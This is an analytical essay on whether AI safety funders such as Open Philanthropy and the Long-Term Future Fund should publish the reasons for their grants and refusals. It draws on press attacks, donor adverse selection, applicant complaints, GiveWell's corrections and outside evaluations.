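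The most detailed of these attacks also shows that an opponent hardly needs a funder's reasoning. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* argues that effective altruists used the Hugging Face break-in, an open letter and a researcher's resignation to build support for slowing AI down. It connects the people involved through their forum accounts, old jobs, political donations, a marriage and past relationships, and Encode through its "publicly disclosed financial supporters". None of its material comes from a funder's explanation of why it made a grant.

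People may disagree on whether publishing researchers' past relationships is scrutiny or harassment, but a funder could not have prevented it by withholding the reasons for its grants, because the names were enough. Withholding the names too might have helped, but funders can also be attacked for secrecy. When a campaign group called Irreplaceable began recruiting student protest leaders in 2026, Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* emphasized that the group's website disclosed no donors. Protos instead connected the group to the Center for AI Safety through a staff member.

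### Old grants on Fox News

In February 2026 Fox News ran a story about Coefficient Giving's past grants for criminal justice reform. A researcher at a conservative group said that Coefficient Giving "quietly funds all kinds of radical projects", including efforts to abolish bail and defund the police. The funder, then called Open Philanthropy, had made these grants over about six years before it handed the programme to a separate organisation in 2021.

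The grants can't have been made very quietly, because Fox News reported exact amounts, including $11,750,000 for the Alliance for Safety and Justice in three donations, $3,259,100 for Color of Change and its affiliates, and $24,000 for the Free Migration Project. Fox News didn't give a source for the figures, but the most likely one is the funder's own grants database. The seven progressive groups for which Fox News gave amounts received about $25 million of the programme's $130 million. Fox News also mentioned, near the end of the story, that some conservative groups had received money, including $612,000 for the American Conservative Union.

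Some of the most provocative material was much newer than the grants. Fox News quoted a 2026 Instagram post in which the Free Migration Project called for the abolition of the US immigration enforcement agency. The project had received $24,000, roughly 0.02% of the programme's money. A grant evaluation written before 2021 could not have addressed that post, and publishing one would not have stopped a reporter from connecting the post to the funding.

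Fox News printed a reply from Coefficient Giving's spokesperson, who said the programme had supported work to improve public safety, cut government spending and keep families together. The spokesperson also pointed out that the First Step Act, a bipartisan reform law signed by Trump, had passed while Open Philanthropy was funding the field.

The Fox News story shows how disclosure can hurt a funder, since exact figures made it easier to write. But publishing more explanation won't reliably prevent the charge of acting "quietly". Open Philanthropy faced that charge even though it was still writing summary pages for most grants in those years, and Fox News quoted none of them. A published explanation does give the funder something better to point to than a statement written after the attack.

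Grants made since mid-2025 usually have no summary page. Opponents can still get the facts they need for a story like this one, but readers miss some of the reasons for the grant that might have answered it.

### Wytham Abbey

Critics of Open Philanthropy often cite its funding of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford meant for conferences, as an example of the harm that silence can do. When the purchase became widely known in 2022, people in effective altruism argued fiercely about it before Open Philanthropy had published even a paragraph on it. They knew the price, but not why a funder that prided itself on cost-effectiveness had spent so much on a country house.

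One critic later wrote that telling the public only the price of the purchase had not increased anyone's confidence in the decision, and that if the aim was to protect the leadership from criticism, it wasn't working. The critic also thought that people involved seemed to admit afterwards that they should have done more research or paid more attention to outside opinion.

Karnofsky's worries about tactics did not apply to the manor house purchase, because no rival lobbyist could have used an explanation of why Oxford needed a conference venue. His worry about reputation did apply, but saying nothing left other people to explain the purchase. A manor house would have looked extravagant even with an early explanation. The case is still better evidence for publishing promptly than for publishing at length, since some of the critics would have disliked the purchase even after reading the full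 file.

A defender of Open Philanthropy worried that if it published its internal analyses, readers would find mistakes, which every analysis contains, and expect staff to answer them. Critics replied that GiveWell publishes its spreadsheets, had recently faced a magazine essay that criticized them, and was still generally well regarded. That is a reasonable reply to the worry about honest mistakes, but it is less reassuring about political attack, because GiveWell's work on mosquito nets has no opponents comparable to the ones AI safety groups now face.

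### Information hazards

A grant report can also contain an information hazard, which is true information whose publication could help someone do harm. For example, a funder might write that a biologist had found a gap in the screening for dangerous DNA orders, or that a group had a reliable way around an AI model's safeguards. Even if the funder left out the method, an attacker would learn from the report that the weakness existed and who knew about it.

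Some applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund asked for privacy because of information hazards. One of the fund's managers thought it very important that at least one fund in the field could support such work without requiring a public report. But the manager said these cases were "very much in the minority" among both the anonymous applications and the anonymous grants, and didn't want to use information hazards as an excuse for making anonymous grants if donors broadly disliked them.

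Consistent with this, few of the anonymous grants in the fund's 2024 report were for biosecurity projects. The fund left a few grants out of the report altogether, and the most dangerous projects might have been among them. But even if all of those grants had involved hazardous information, the fund could have discussed most of the others without that risk.

A funder can usually leave out hazardous details and still publish the rest of an evaluation. Suppose it supports a team that tests whether AI models can help someone make a biological weapon. The funder shouldn't publish the questions that produced alarming answers, but it could still say whether the team was competent, why the team needed that much money and how the team handled dangerous results. Someone with enough technical knowledge would have to check the text before publication, which adds to the staff time, and a cautious funder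 might reasonably decide that publishing an evaluation of a small grant isn't worth the trouble.

### How far the reasons reach

The argument that publishing helps opponents is strongest for political plans still under way. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political group opposed to restrictive AI rules, is spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races. The group has received $25 million from OpenAI's president and his wife and $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm. Such a group could benefit from a published evaluation that explains which lawmakers a grantee hopes to persuade. The danger mostly passes after the vote, unless the grantee plans to use the same approach again.

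Many AI safety grants involve no plan of this kind. Open Philanthropy could have explained why it preferred FAR.AI's researchers to another group's without revealing anything about a bill, and could have said less about the governance team funded by the same grant.

The case for withholding the reasons for old grants is weak. Fox News used names, grant amounts and what the grantees said later, not the funder's reasons. An old explanation might contain an embarrassing sentence, like the one in the fellowship document, but a funder can check for such sentences before publishing.

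The risk of publishing a funder's doubts about a grantee is harder to judge. A policy group that testifies to Congress would have good reason to fear that an opponent could tell the committee that even the group's own funder had questioned its research. Neither Fox News nor The Stanford Review quoted a funder's doubts, but few have been published. Open Philanthropy's blunt page on MIRI has been online for ten years, which at least shows that an AI safety group can survive such criticism.

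Publishing doubts about grantees could sometimes help funders answer the charge that they and their grantees all belong to one network. The Stanford Review thought Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was suspect partly because of Coefficient Giving's money. If Coefficient Giving had published any doubts about Redwood's work, readers could have seen that the two organisations sometimes disagreed.

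## What donors, applicants and critics do with published reasons

An AI safety group that asks a private donor for $50,000 has often already asked the larger funders. If those funders refused, the donor usually doesn't know why. The group may have been outside the funders' remit, or the funders may have found a serious problem with it. This exposes the donor to what economists call adverse selection, in which a disproportionate number of the projects still looking for money are ones that better-informed funders have examined and turned down.

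Zhang, of the Long-Term Future Fund, listed some anonymised cases. One academic's proposal seemed original until a scientist in a neighbouring field said it was a common line of inquiry there. Other applicants had received an earlier grant and produced nothing, or had given the fund reason to doubt their integrity. Many of the rejected projects on his list later got funding elsewhere. Several donors told one of his colleagues that they had paid for a project because they were confident the fund would support it and they could do so faster. In several of those cases, the fund had already rejected the project.

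### What an unexplained refusal tells a donor

To see how much a donor can infer from a refusal, suppose 100 groups apply to a large funder and 50 are worthwhile, meaning that a donor who knew everything about them would be glad to have paid. The funder's judgement is good but imperfect, so it backs 35 of the worthwhile groups (70%) and 10 of the others (20%). Of the 55 groups it leaves unfunded, 15 are worthwhile, so a donor who picks one of the 55 at random has about a 27% chance (15/55) of supporting a worthwhile group.

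| What the donor knows about the group | Chance that it is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| It applied to the funder, outcome unknown | 50% |
| The funder backed it | 78% |
| The funder judged it and refused | 27% |
| The funder refused it as out of scope, without judging it | 50% |

The last row holds only if groups outside the funder's scope are as good on average as the rest, the funder refused them before forming a view of their quality, and it is telling the truth. Funders may be tempted to say "out of scope" because it is kinder than the real reason, and if they often do, donors can't rely on it. All the percentages are invented, since no funder has published how often it is right.

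A donor who hears only "no" has to average over refusals about scope and refusals made after judging the group. If half of all refusals were about scope, the chance would be about 39%. The donor would then be too hopeful about groups the funder had judged and rejected, and too pessimistic about those it had never judged.

Donors can also do their own research. Suppose a donor independently investigates a group the funder turned down, is as accurate as the funder, and likes the group. If the donor doesn't know about the refusal, the group seems 78% likely to be worthwhile. Knowing about it lowers this to 57%, which may still be good enough. But if the donor had read that the funder's only objection was, say, an unproven director, and knew the director's earlier work well, the refusal would hardly matter.

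In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy warned readers against guessing why it had turned a group down, because most of the guesses he had seen were wrong. Very often, he wrote, Open Philanthropy thought the work was good but was the wrong funder for it or had other priorities that quarter. If nine in ten refusals were of that kind, an unexplained refusal would lower the chance in the example only from 50% to 48%. He didn't say what the share was, so donors can't tell whether to treat a refusal as a serious warning or as almost no information. They could if Open Philanthropy published a yearly count of refusals by reason, without names.

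Open Philanthropy has sometimes stated the limits of its scope clearly. In an early post about why it wasn't funding organisations that promote effective altruism, it said this did not mean it had judged them unfavourably, and it encouraged individual donors to support them. Statements like this move a donor from 27% back towards 50%.

When a reader asked, Muehlhauser confirmed another limit that his post had left out. Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. Until that public exchange, people choosing careers could not take this limit into account. The reader argued that when one funder matters so much to a field, people need to know what it won't support. Someone who cares about a neglected area might, for example, decide to earn money and donate to it instead of founding a group that the main funder will never back. Muehlhauser doubted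 that this should change many plans, because his team could find other donors for such work and the real shortage was of promising groups. Another commenter disagreed with him.

Donors also have more reason to worry about adverse selection when a bad grant can do serious harm. Someone at Manifund compared small AI safety grants to early investments in start-ups, where one huge success makes up for many failures. Suppose that out of 100 projects, one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing. Funding all of them does 600 units of good. If instead two do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding them all leaves the world 1,000 units worse off, and careful screening becomes much more valuable. Another forum user similarly advises donors to check with professional grantmakers when the gift is large, the project is risky or the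 group has been around for years. A small new project may never have reached the big funders.

### Published verdicts and copying

Zhang opposed publishing his fund's reasons for rejections, arguing in part that this could make donors worse at judging. He wrote that the fund's choices were highly subjective and that other funders might follow them if they were published. Economists call this an information cascade. Each funder sees that the previous ones refused and refuses as well, so a long series of refusals is based on a single evaluation.

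In the example, if a second funder with the same accuracy independently refuses a group, the chance that the group is worthwhile falls from 27% to 12%. If the second funder merely copied the first, the chance should stay at 27%, but a donor who doesn't know about the copying will think it is 12%. If the first funder was wrong, a worthwhile group could lose every source of money because of one mistake.

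One of Zhang's cases shows how a published doubt could do this. He had minor concerns about an applicant's history and started to investigate, but another funder gave the applicant money first, apparently without looking into those concerns. Zhang later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of them had come true. If he had published them, the other funder might have held back too.

Funders and donors also copy refusals that nobody has explained. When the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, one reader found its case strong but declined to rely on it, unable to tell from outside whether the group was offending people in Congress or whether its proposals were realistic. The large funders could see the same case and still weren't funding the group, so the reader deferred to them. Another commenter replied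 that donors who follow large funders without understanding their motives can never make funding more diverse.

One donor said that, as a rule of thumb, they avoided anything Open Philanthropy had funded, because they thought the funder had bad judgement on AI policy. A reader found it strange to treat a funder's approval as evidence against a group. With published reasons, the donor could have ignored the judgements about policy and still used what Open Philanthropy had learned about a group's management.

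The danger that donors will copy a funder's verdict seems to come mostly from publishing verdicts without reasons. If a funder publishes only "rejected", donors have no way to check the verdict before copying it. If the funder adds that it doubts the team can lobby effectively, a donor who knows Congress can judge whether that doubt is justified. Some donors will still copy the verdict without reading the reasons, and nobody seems to have measured how many.

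Funders can also encourage independent judgement by depending less on each other's money. EA Funds began separating from Open Philanthropy in 2023, partly to bring more perspectives into the field and to make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, according to *EA Funds organisational update*. A fund whose staff feel free to disagree is more useful to donors if donors can see where it has disagreed.

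### New donors from AI companies

The number of donors facing these decisions may soon rise sharply. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) estimated in May that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to American giving. Much of it would come from the OpenAI Foundation, whose 26% stake in OpenAI she valued at about $220 billion. The rest would come from the Anthropic founders' pledge and from Anthropic employees, whose donations the company matches on unusually generous terms.

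The estimate assumes these donors will pay out about 10% of their philanthropic assets each year, so $37 billion a year implies assets of about $370 billion. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* pointed out that in two earlier waves of new wealth, the rich gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year, despite public campaigns to make them give more. At that rate, donors with $370 billion would give roughly $4 billion to $6 billion a year. The same contributor thought the estimate could also be far too low.

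*Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* adds that founders and employees may not honour pledges they made before their companies went public. They may also put much of the money into donor-advised funds, where it counts as given but can wait years before it reaches a charity. The paper also says that the OpenAI Foundation, as a private foundation, would have to pay out 5% a year, or about $11 billion on Ransohoff's valuation.

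Several organisations have since repeated the estimate, including the Center for Global Development in *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, but that doesn't make it more certain. Stan calls it a modelled projection and says her outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified Coefficient Giving's expectations. Berger puts the figure at about $40 billion a year, close to the low end of Stan's range, and compares it to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations.

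The timing is a little clearer than the amount. Countryman-Quiroz (2026) wrote in August that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to list soon after SpaceX, whose listing had created an estimated 4,400 millionaires. Anthropic has since listed, though many of its employees must wait until spring 2027 to donate most of their shares, and OpenAI has yet to list. Not all of this money will go to AI safety, but Ransohoff expects much of the early spending to focus on making the arrival of advanced AI go well. Funders therefore probably have some months to publish more before many of the new donors choose where to give.

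How much these donors can learn depends on their wealth. Longview advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, and its recommendations include numerical predictions of what a grant will achieve, which clients can later compare with the results. Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures by late 2024. Tuna explained in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that Coefficient Giving offers such donors pooled funds, research and grants that are ready to make. A donor at Tuna's level also has knowledgeable colleagues to ask. She said she came to feel the urgency of AI safety by watching the evidence accumulate and by trusting the colleagues closest to it.

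An engineer with $20,000 to give can judge a group only from a database entry, perhaps an old summary page, and whatever the group writes about itself. The new Transformative AI Fund plans to publish quarterly reports with a few representative write-ups, the first due before the end of 2026, but it began with only about $1 million.

The number of advisers also limits how much private advice donors can get. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which explains why Coefficient Giving is hiring, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions on AI safety and governance within several years, but most of that money is held up because there are so few advisers. An adviser who explains a grant by phone has to repeat the explanation for each donor, whereas any number of donors can read a written one. The hours spent writing it are therefore easier to justify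 now than when one couple supplied nearly all the money.

### The Center for AI Policy's complaint

Applicants want to know what a funder is looking for and whether to apply again. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, has given the most detailed public account of failing to find out. His group tried to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. In 2025 he warned that it would close within 30 days unless it found new money, and it soon stopped work. A later summary of the closure also listed internal problems, including hiring mistakes, as causes.

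Green-Lowe had approached five large AI safety funders and published much of what they told him. Open Philanthropy's final email was the most informative. In it, Open Philanthropy praised the group's thinking on policy but refused to fund it. It said that donors' money for lobbying organisations was scarce, partly because US tax law treats gifts to them less favourably, so such groups had to meet an especially high standard. It also doubted the group's "political aptitudes" and found its lobbying record better than expected but still too weak. In the worked example's terms, the refusal was partly about scope and partly about quality.

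Longview wrote only that it knew of more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection saying it had too many applications to give feedback. Evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered anonymous comments, and one evaluator admitted they weren't a Washington insider and were "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Macroscopic Ventures, a smaller funder, sent a brief rejection.

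Green-Lowe complained that nobody had given him scores, targets or weights. He didn't know how many meetings with officials or edits to bills a funder expected for $2 million. If he had known in 2023, he wrote, he might have turned the work down or run the group differently. He had spent five years helping about 30 counties choose which homelessness services to fund. In that process, a housing programme could earn up to three points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Federal law required this procedure, and everyone could see the final scores.

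He wanted AI safety funders to write similar scoring guides but remain free to overrule the total score if they explained why. He calculated that half a percent of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants would pay for a few people to do this. A guide would also help funders notice when they were favouring work that felt familiar. He had looked up the backgrounds of staff at the five funders and counted about four academic-style researchers for every political advocate.

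Funders answered parts of the argument. One grantmaker worried that groups would chase the targets, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staff in Congress. Green-Lowe replied that funders could score the quality of meetings too. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that no functional fund used formal criteria, but Green-Lowe's examples contradict this. Another manager had once suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later decided that good estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative guesses.

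Open Philanthropy does publish criteria for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and awareness of risks, and says it considers them "holistically". Beyond that, it doesn't seem to have answered Green-Lowe's complaint publicly. He sent the five funders his final post a week before publishing it, and several people suggested factual corrections, but he thought none of these affected his main point.

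Scoring guides would probably work less well in AI policy than in homelessness services. A county can count apartments, but as Green-Lowe himself stressed, nobody can observe how much a policy paper or a meeting reduced the risk of disaster. He would have learned from a guide what the funder valued, but not whether it valued the right things. Even so, that would have been useful to someone deciding whom to hire. Green-Lowe was a disappointed applicant, so his account of his group's merits calls for some caution, but the emails he published support his description of how little most of the funders explained.

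Without clear reasons from funders, other people guessed at them. One forum user suggested that funders had lost confidence because the group's co-founder had left within a year. Green-Lowe at first thought the departure relevant but not decisive, and wrote that he was still confused about the refusals. Later in the same discussion, he agreed that the departure was among the most important parts of the story. Open Philanthropy's email doesn't mention the co-founder.

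Apart Research, which runs AI safety research programmes, had a related complaint about Open Philanthropy. It thought it had been unlucky with the depth of the reviews and had missed the chance to respond to the funder's doubts. GiveWell gives charities that chance by letting them comment on a draft. A funder could let applicants respond privately, and those who wanted donors to see the reasons could then publish them, as Green-Lowe did. Other applicants could keep their rejections private.

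### What GiveWell changed after criticism

A full evaluation is more useful to critics than an email because they can check it for mistakes. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, examined GiveWell's public calculations for deworming, which treats children for parasitic worms in the hope that they will earn more as adults. The institute argued that GiveWell had wrongly assumed the effect on earnings would stay the same throughout working life. GiveWell didn't accept the whole critique, but it expected to lower its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30%. It also said that if it had made the correction earlier, it would have recommended $2 million to $8 million less for deworming since late 2019.

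GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest that year drew 49 entries and awarded two first prizes of $20,000 each. Noah Haber won one for arguing that GiveWell handled uncertainty badly and was therefore likely to divide its money poorly between programmes. Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present won the other for proposing changes to GiveWell's analysis of water chlorination. Overall, these changes made one programme that GiveWell supported look less cost-effective.

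These results suggest that public feedback can be more useful than Karnofsky found it, at least when readers have spreadsheets to check and a reason to spend weeks on them. They don't show how much GiveWell's grants improved. The deworming case is the more convincing of the two, because a changed grant is stronger evidence than a prize, which shows only that GiveWell found a criticism valuable. A forum user also credited GiveWell's openness with its decisions to drop whole programmes, but new trial results can lead to such decisions without outside criticism.

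Few AI safety grants rest on a calculation that a stranger could repeat, so funders could expect a different sort of correction. A reader might know that someone else had already tried a proposed method, or that a group's claimed success in Congress was really another group's work. Zhang sometimes had to find such facts by asking around until he reached someone in the right field.

### Whether criticism makes openness too costly

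Funders may fear such readers even though they need them. In the 2024 discussion of Grilo's proposal for longer write-ups, the defender of Open Philanthropy who feared that readers would seize on its mistakes also thought it a great loss that so many valuable analyses stayed private, including some pretty good ones he had seen. He blamed this on readers, who he said expected staff to respond to errors that weren't worth fixing.

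He compared a good evaluation to open-source software, which people use and improve without expecting it to be bug-free. If nobody could find an important mistake in Open Philanthropy's analyses, he would conclude that it was spending far too long on each one. He wanted readers to criticise freely but judge the people who made mistakes less harshly.

Others thought he underestimated readers. One took GiveWell's judgement much more seriously because it published its spreadsheets. Another argued that finding even a few serious errors would be worth the effort if correcting them changed whether a grant went ahead or how large it was. A good argument for short pages is that a mistake in a five-paragraph summary is more likely to matter than one in a 30-page file, since a short text contains mainly the facts the decision depends on. One commenter suggested publishing small pieces of analysis before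 a decision, while a correction could still change it.

Readers' responses to AI safety funders provide some evidence for both sides. When Habryka published his unusually thorough evaluations in 2019, a commenter predicted that some of the replies would discourage people from becoming grantmakers, even more from publishing their reasons, and most of all from discussing those reasons with readers. Grantees who expected ridicule might also refuse to let a funder discuss them in public. Yet the commenter thought public discussion of grants was particularly important because the field had too few people able to vet projects. Habryka later agreed that readers should be less nitpicky, and said he had published his rough evaluations partly to live up to that view.

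But grants with very little explanation have also drawn fierce criticism. One forum user attacked Open Philanthropy's grant of about half a million dollars to Helena, which the critic thought had no record in the health security work the money was for. The critic asked how Open Philanthropy had justified the grant and what it would pay for, questions that a page of reasons normally answers. Another user noted that few foundations explain their grants any better, and suggested that Open Philanthropy keep its short entries but reply in detail when readers challenged a particular grant. That would save time, but staff would mostly explain grants that had already annoyed someone, so readers would learn little about the usual quality of the decisions.

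Open Philanthropy once told critics of another grant that if the episode led them to trust its decisions less, that was "a good thing", because others shouldn't assume that all its decisions were correct. Without reasons to examine, donors can hardly tell which grants to doubt, so they can only trust the funder a little less on all of them.

The dispute depends partly on how much criticism could harm a funder. Grilo pointed out that criticism would hardly threaten Open Philanthropy's income, which came mostly from one couple. But its staff would personally bear most of the unpleasantness.

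### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Critics also check grant pages for personal ties. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, over three years. The grant page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, its executive director. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

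Open Philanthropy also explained on the page that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, and less from the money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. Readers could therefore see why Open Philanthropy wanted an unusually close relationship and why its judgement of OpenAI might not be impartial. A tax filing or a database entry would have shown only a large grant to a research nonprofit.

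Open Philanthropy itself had warned of this problem in 2016. It wrote that staff with many connections in a field can find it hard to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it, and that this greatly raises the risk of misjudging the evidence. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, because the people best able to assess a researcher have often worked or lived with them.

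Because Open Philanthropy disclosed the ties, outsiders can compare them with another funder's practice. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once said that its managers would definitely stay out of decisions about a romantic partner, very likely stay out if they shared a home or an employer with the applicant, and usually just disclose weaker connections. By that standard, someone who lived with two of OpenAI's researchers would very likely have stepped aside. Open Philanthropy had its own rules, and the disclosure doesn't prove that the ties influenced the grant, but readers can use it to ask who else examined the case and whether that person had ties to OpenAI.

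The disclosure also gave critics something they could quote for years, and Politico's 2023 article on the AI policy fellows mentioned both the grant and Karnofsky's marriage. But the marriage was public knowledge, and if reporters had discovered the engagement for themselves, it would have looked much worse next to a $30 million grant.

Financial ties may soon matter more than shared houses. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations, because the donors who pay for it hold their wealth in the companies' shares. An Anthropic employee who funds a group that tests Anthropic's models has an obvious conflict of interest, and an adviser who recommends the group to that employee has a lesser one. A fund could disclose such a conflict in one sentence on the grant page without revealing what it thought of the group.

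## Evaluations by outsiders without the funder's files

Anyone can read an AI safety group's research, look up its budget and publish an opinion on whether it deserves more money. Several people have tried this since 2016, mostly working alone, and how much they could evaluate depended a lot on what the funders and the groups had already published.

### Larks's yearly reviews

The longest-running outside reviews were by a forum writer who uses the name Larks. Every year from 2016 to 2021, Larks read what AI safety organisations had produced in the past year and reviewed it for donors, a job Larks likened to GiveWell's and a securities analyst's. Larks compared each organisation's output with its budget to gauge roughly how much research a dollar had bought on average, and its cash reserves with its budget to see how urgently it needed money.

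This method works best for groups that publish papers. A policy group that spent the year in private meetings would look idle, and a group's average results per dollar last year are only a rough guide to what the next dollar will achieve. Trazzi (2025) also noted in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* that the reviews included no concrete measures of impact. But the reviews were broad. A writer who summarised alignment research for a newsletter thought each one showed how much work the newsletter had missed.

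In *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, Eevee (2023) asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum why there was no equivalent of GiveWell for projects meant to improve the long-term future, which include much of AI safety. Larks replied that their own reviews had done something like this, but had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work", and it was never clear how many people they helped. The reviews did well in the forum's voting, but so did posts that took much less effort. Some donors said they had used the reviews, sometimes years later, but generally couldn't say how much difference this had made. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, but Larks heard about it long afterwards and didn't know of anything Suleyman had done as a result.

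Austin Chen of Manifund offered to pay for reports on 2022 and 2023, but Larks doesn't seem to have resumed. A later survey of the field, Gavin's *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, describes who is working on what and isn't mainly meant to direct donations. Gavin suggested that donors use Manifund or the Long-Term Future Fund because specialists there would choose for them, which meant relying on funders' judgment again.

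### What became of 23 grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, took on the narrower task of finding out what had happened to the people one fund had paid. He chose the fund's rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He briefly searched Google and two forums for each grantee, contacted very few people, and aimed for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time.

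| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | 100% |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

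Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, though Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%. Both figures are uncertain because he could find the least information about the category that received the most money. If all six grants in that category had gone well, the share would rise to 74%. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grantees, he learned that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

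The phrase "as successful as expected" makes sense only if someone has written down what to expect, and the fund's managers had done so in their long write-ups from that period. For example, Sempere could quote the roughly 20,000 views that each of Robert Miles's videos about AI alignment was getting when the fund granted him $39,000. The nine videos Miles made over the next two years averaged 107,000 views. Sempere still couldn't say whether they turned any viewers into researchers or donors.

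Even with the write-ups, he found the reasoning behind some grants unclear. He did not evaluate the fund's first two rounds, which had no informative write-ups. Someone repeating his evaluation for the fund's 2023 report could read the managers' reasons for very few of the grants.

Sempere started with public information and assessed the grantees one by one, but he published just two of the assessments. His reasons were much the same as a funder's. He thought most of the grantees had taken worthwhile risks, and that a bad public review could make them feel worse or lead other people to treat them poorly. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful. He was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done something similar.

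Sempere also kept it private because a mistaken review could do a person disproportionate harm. Eight days later, his *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (Sempere, 2021) reported two significant errors and about half a dozen minor ones in his earlier work on 24 grants. If he had published everything, serious mistakes about perhaps one grantee in twelve would have been online.

Sempere wrote the *Shallow evaluations* to see how useful numerical evaluation could be for longtermist organisations. He went through the questions someone would have to answer to quantify each organisation's impact, and answered some of them. He did not produce estimates that could rank the organisations, which would have required putting numbers on all the remaining uncertainties and converting every organisation's results into a common unit. He mostly skipped the groups that Larks reviewed, to keep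 the work manageable. Larks stopped after that year's review, and after that neither of them covered the alignment groups.

### Zvi's guides

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had an advantage over Larks and Sempere because he had been an evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process in 2021, 2024 and 2025. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the second edition of his guide, Zvi (2025) published what he had learned about organisations in the last two of those rounds and added some that hadn't applied. He may have kept going partly because, unlike Larks, he was evaluating applications anyway, and because anonymous donors supported his writing with essentially no conditions.

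He warned readers that, although he had put in well over the required hours in both years, he didn't have time to seriously investigate every promising application and relied heavily on rules of thumb. He told donors planning a large gift to do their own research, and urged everyone to fund only groups whose approach they agreed with.

Zvi gave his full opinion of every organisation on the list, but he offered to remove any that asked, for any reason. He also silently left out organisations he considered a poor use of extra money and those he thought his honest opinion would hurt. He had raised the bar for inclusion too, because the post was already very long. A group may therefore be missing because Zvi thought badly of it, because it asked to be removed, or because he never looked at it. Donors can use the guide to find groups worth considering, but they can learn almost nothing from it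 about which to avoid.

The offer to remove organisations probably saved a lot of work. Zvi wrote what he thought instead of negotiating the wording with each group, as GiveWell did. He promised to correct errors at least until the end of the year, but said that in most cases he had no time to debate further.

### Twenty hours on an AI safety GiveWell

In 2025 Lydia Nottingham spent about 20 hours exploring whether Manifund could publish rigorous evaluations of AI safety groups, as GiveWell does for global health. There were more than 50 organisations, too many to evaluate at once, so she narrowed the field to nonprofits developing ways to make superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people) safe in itself, rather than ways to check whether companies should build or release it. She listed thirteen, six of which were publicly asking for donations: the Center for AI Safety, Simplex,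 Orthogonal, Coordinal Research, Luthien and CORAL.

Nottingham did not rank the six, because she was "pretty unsure" how to. Much of what she wanted to know was in funders' files. Open Philanthropy had funded Timaeus, a research group on her list, several months after Timaeus got a start-up grant through Manifund. She wanted to know why Open Philanthropy had picked Timaeus over the others, but couldn't tell whether the others had applied. Longview featured only three AI grants, too few for her to see how it made decisions. Donors on Manifund often had only a group's own appeal to judge by, and sometimes the fact that nobody else had funded it, which raised the problem of adverse selection.

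Nottingham concluded that Manifund lacked the resources to evaluate every organisation by hand, and she suggested new features for its website instead. She expected she would have written something quite different after 100 hours. With more time she could have read the groups' research and interviewed their staff, but she still couldn't have found out whom Open Philanthropy had turned down unless someone told her.

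GiveWiki dealt with the lack of information by scoring and ranking projects according to which donors had supported them. But 22 AI safety projects were close together at the top, with scores between 186 and 213, and GiveWiki thought the tenth was probably hardly worse than the first. The scores also depended on earlier donors having had good reasons for their support, and GiveWiki's readers couldn't see those reasons.

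### Ten researcher-days with some of the files

Giving What We Can has come closest to seeing what funders keep private. It lacks the capacity to evaluate individual charities, so it assesses the funds and evaluators that do. In late 2023 it assessed six, including the Long-Term Future Fund and a Longview fund now called the Emerging Challenges Fund. According to its report *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, it spent about ten researcher-days on each, much of that on planning, internal discussion and correspondence.

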